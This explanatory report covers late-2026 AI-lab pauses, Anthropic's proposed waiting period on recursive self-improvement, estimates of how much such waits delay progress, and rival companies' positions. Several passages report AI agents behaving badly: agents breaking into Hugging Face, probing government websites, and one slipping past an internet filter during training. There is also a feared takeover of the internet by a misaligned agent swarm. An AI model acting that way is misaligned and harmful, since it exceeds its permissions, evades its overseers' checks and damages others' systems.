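| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | No published end date | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |
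| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days per model | The calendar |
| Anthropic's release hold | General release of some new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse |
| Proposed US law | Use of much more capable models in capability research | 60 to 90 days per model | The calendar, unless an agency extends the wait |

### OpenAI's two pauses

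In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter on "pacing the frontier," a phrase that Anthropic's Dario Amodei later adopted for his own proposals. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI afterward took a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, as it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

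The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

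That pause has at least partly ended. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by November 26, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi). On November 30 the company referred to the pause in the past tense and said it had come at a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The article gives no end date, and the new releases don't show when training resumed, because OpenAI could have done much of the training before the pause.

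### The case for an extra year or two

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

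Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that his other proposed uses for the time include interpretability, testing and more careful operations.

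His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

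Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Evaluators could check whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so, though their presence alone doesn't slow research.

### From a general call to a waiting period

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Amodei still rejected a complete halt, arguing that it was infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build AI safely and bring great benefits.

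The most specific part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter training data, which is already routine, to models building their successors without human involvement. He wants to stop companies from reaching that second stage. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would give people time to study a model before it was used to build the next one, without requiring regulators to decide how much automation is too much.

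Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier and exempts safety, security and alignment research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Anthropic also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to run it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The decision was at least a month old by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month."

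### How many generations fit into a year

Suppose it takes *d* days to build each generation of models, and the company then waits *w* days before using the new model to build the next. If nothing useful for the next model happens during the wait, then:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (d + w)

With a new generation every two months, *d* is about 61 days. A 14-day wait reduces the number of generations per year from 6 to 4.9, and a 60-day wait reduces it to 3. The table shows the same calculation for longer and shorter cycles.

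| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Two months | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| One month | 12 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A fixed wait has little effect when generations take half a year but a large effect when they take a week. A company that waits 60 days each time can't complete more than about six generations a year, however much AI shortens the rest of the work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

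The formula exaggerates the delay if useful work continues during the wait. Researchers can still use the previous model, which may be almost as good. Suppose research would go 1.2 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 50 days with the new one, so they lose only 10 days. A two-month generation then takes about 71 days, which allows 5.2 generations a year instead of 3. A 14-day wait allows 5.8 instead of 4.9. If the new model would double the speed of research, researchers lose 30 days during a 60-day wait, and four generations fit into a year.

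Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes no overlap and supposes that six more generations separate today's models from AI that Anthropic could no longer stop. The 14-day waits would then add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Amodei and the 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

Other estimates assume that research continues with the older model during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new AI model, but both are well short of Amodei's extra year or two.

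Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published the following estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

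These medians are highly uncertain, and they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's results, since both analyses come from the same group's modeling. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the law counted their combined effect.

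Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's research continues during it. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead over a competitor while barely changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

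### Checking the delay from outside

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, because Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models in November and could keep improving them without a new pretraining run.

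Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither point shows how much longer Anthropic waited than it otherwise would have.

Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they saw training schedules and records of computer use. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Without those schedules, evaluators can't confirm that a run started later than planned.

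The 14-day wait has clearer dates, but its exemption for safety work is less clear because Anthropic decides what counts, even when an experiment advances both safety and capabilities. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or publish a log of how Anthropic used the model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," which is why he wants a law.

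### When rivals keep going

A company that slows down alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. A commenter defending Anthropic under StanislavKrym's post gave a hypothetical example. Suppose powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and nobody follows, the chance falls to 60%.

Häggström and others who want Anthropic to stop alone hope that doing so would raise awareness of the danger. Suppose a stop has a probability *q* of persuading everyone to slow down, and that a general slowdown raises the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice if:

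0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

This requires *q* to be above 57%. But if Anthropic's chance of success is 65% instead of 80%, the threshold falls to about 14%. The disagreement therefore depends as much on how much one trusts Anthropic to build the technology safely as on how rivals would react. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Häggström also rejects this kind of bargaining on moral grounds, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

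Competition with China makes a slowdown harder. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a slowdown that delayed American models by one or two years would erase that lead. Amodei wants to preserve the lead with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

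Lifland expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, so he concludes that domestic measures can't provide enough time. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

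### Progress that builds up during a pause

If a company postpones a training run but keeps buying chips and improving its methods, the next run can make up some of the lost time. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, or about 20% every six weeks (5^(6/52) ≈ 1.2). If Anthropic follows that trend, the run it starts in January could use about 20% more compute than one started six weeks earlier, in November. It could also use methods improved during those six weeks, so the model would be more capable, though it would arrive later.

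If a pause of this kind stopped new pretraining for a year, the first run afterward could be five times as large as the last one before it. Safety researchers would gain a year to study existing models, but the next model might differ from them much more than usual.

This is a reason to choose carefully what to slow. Lifland favors caps on the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. With less compute for experiments, researchers would discover fewer new methods during the slowdown, although the world's supply of chips would keep growing. A waiting period also slows research, but only by the extra speed the new model would have added over the old one. A pause can still be useful despite the buildup, because researchers can use the time to secure model weights or fix known faults, even if capabilities later catch up with the trend.

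### Rules that incumbents can afford

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the proposed law would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its November share listing, can easily pay for testing and evaluators, while a newcomer would have far less money to cover the same costs.

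The law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Its effect on a company trying to catch up would depend largely on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If new models are compared with the best model in the industry, only leaders would have to wait, and followers could close the gap. If they are compared with the company's own previous model, a follower would wait as often as the leader and might find it harder to catch up.

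Amodei also opposes two provisions that would help large companies. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the federal law. But in October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. Tech Trenches writes that the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy official later said the company would revise that language.

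### Positions in early December

The proposed waiting period had little visible support from the US government. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins." The government has since supported voluntary outside evaluation and set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither limits the pace of development. When Amodei published his second essay, Tech Trenches found that the speed limit had no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee behind it.

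Google's position is mixed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, Alberto reports. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. It was therefore still releasing new frontier models while Anthropic delayed its next training run, though the releases don't show how long Google tested the models.

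Meta has been less receptive to proposals to slow development. ETV Bharat reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI supports limits but hasn't endorsed Amodei's waiting period. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on its perplexity measure, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument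 that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI set no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.
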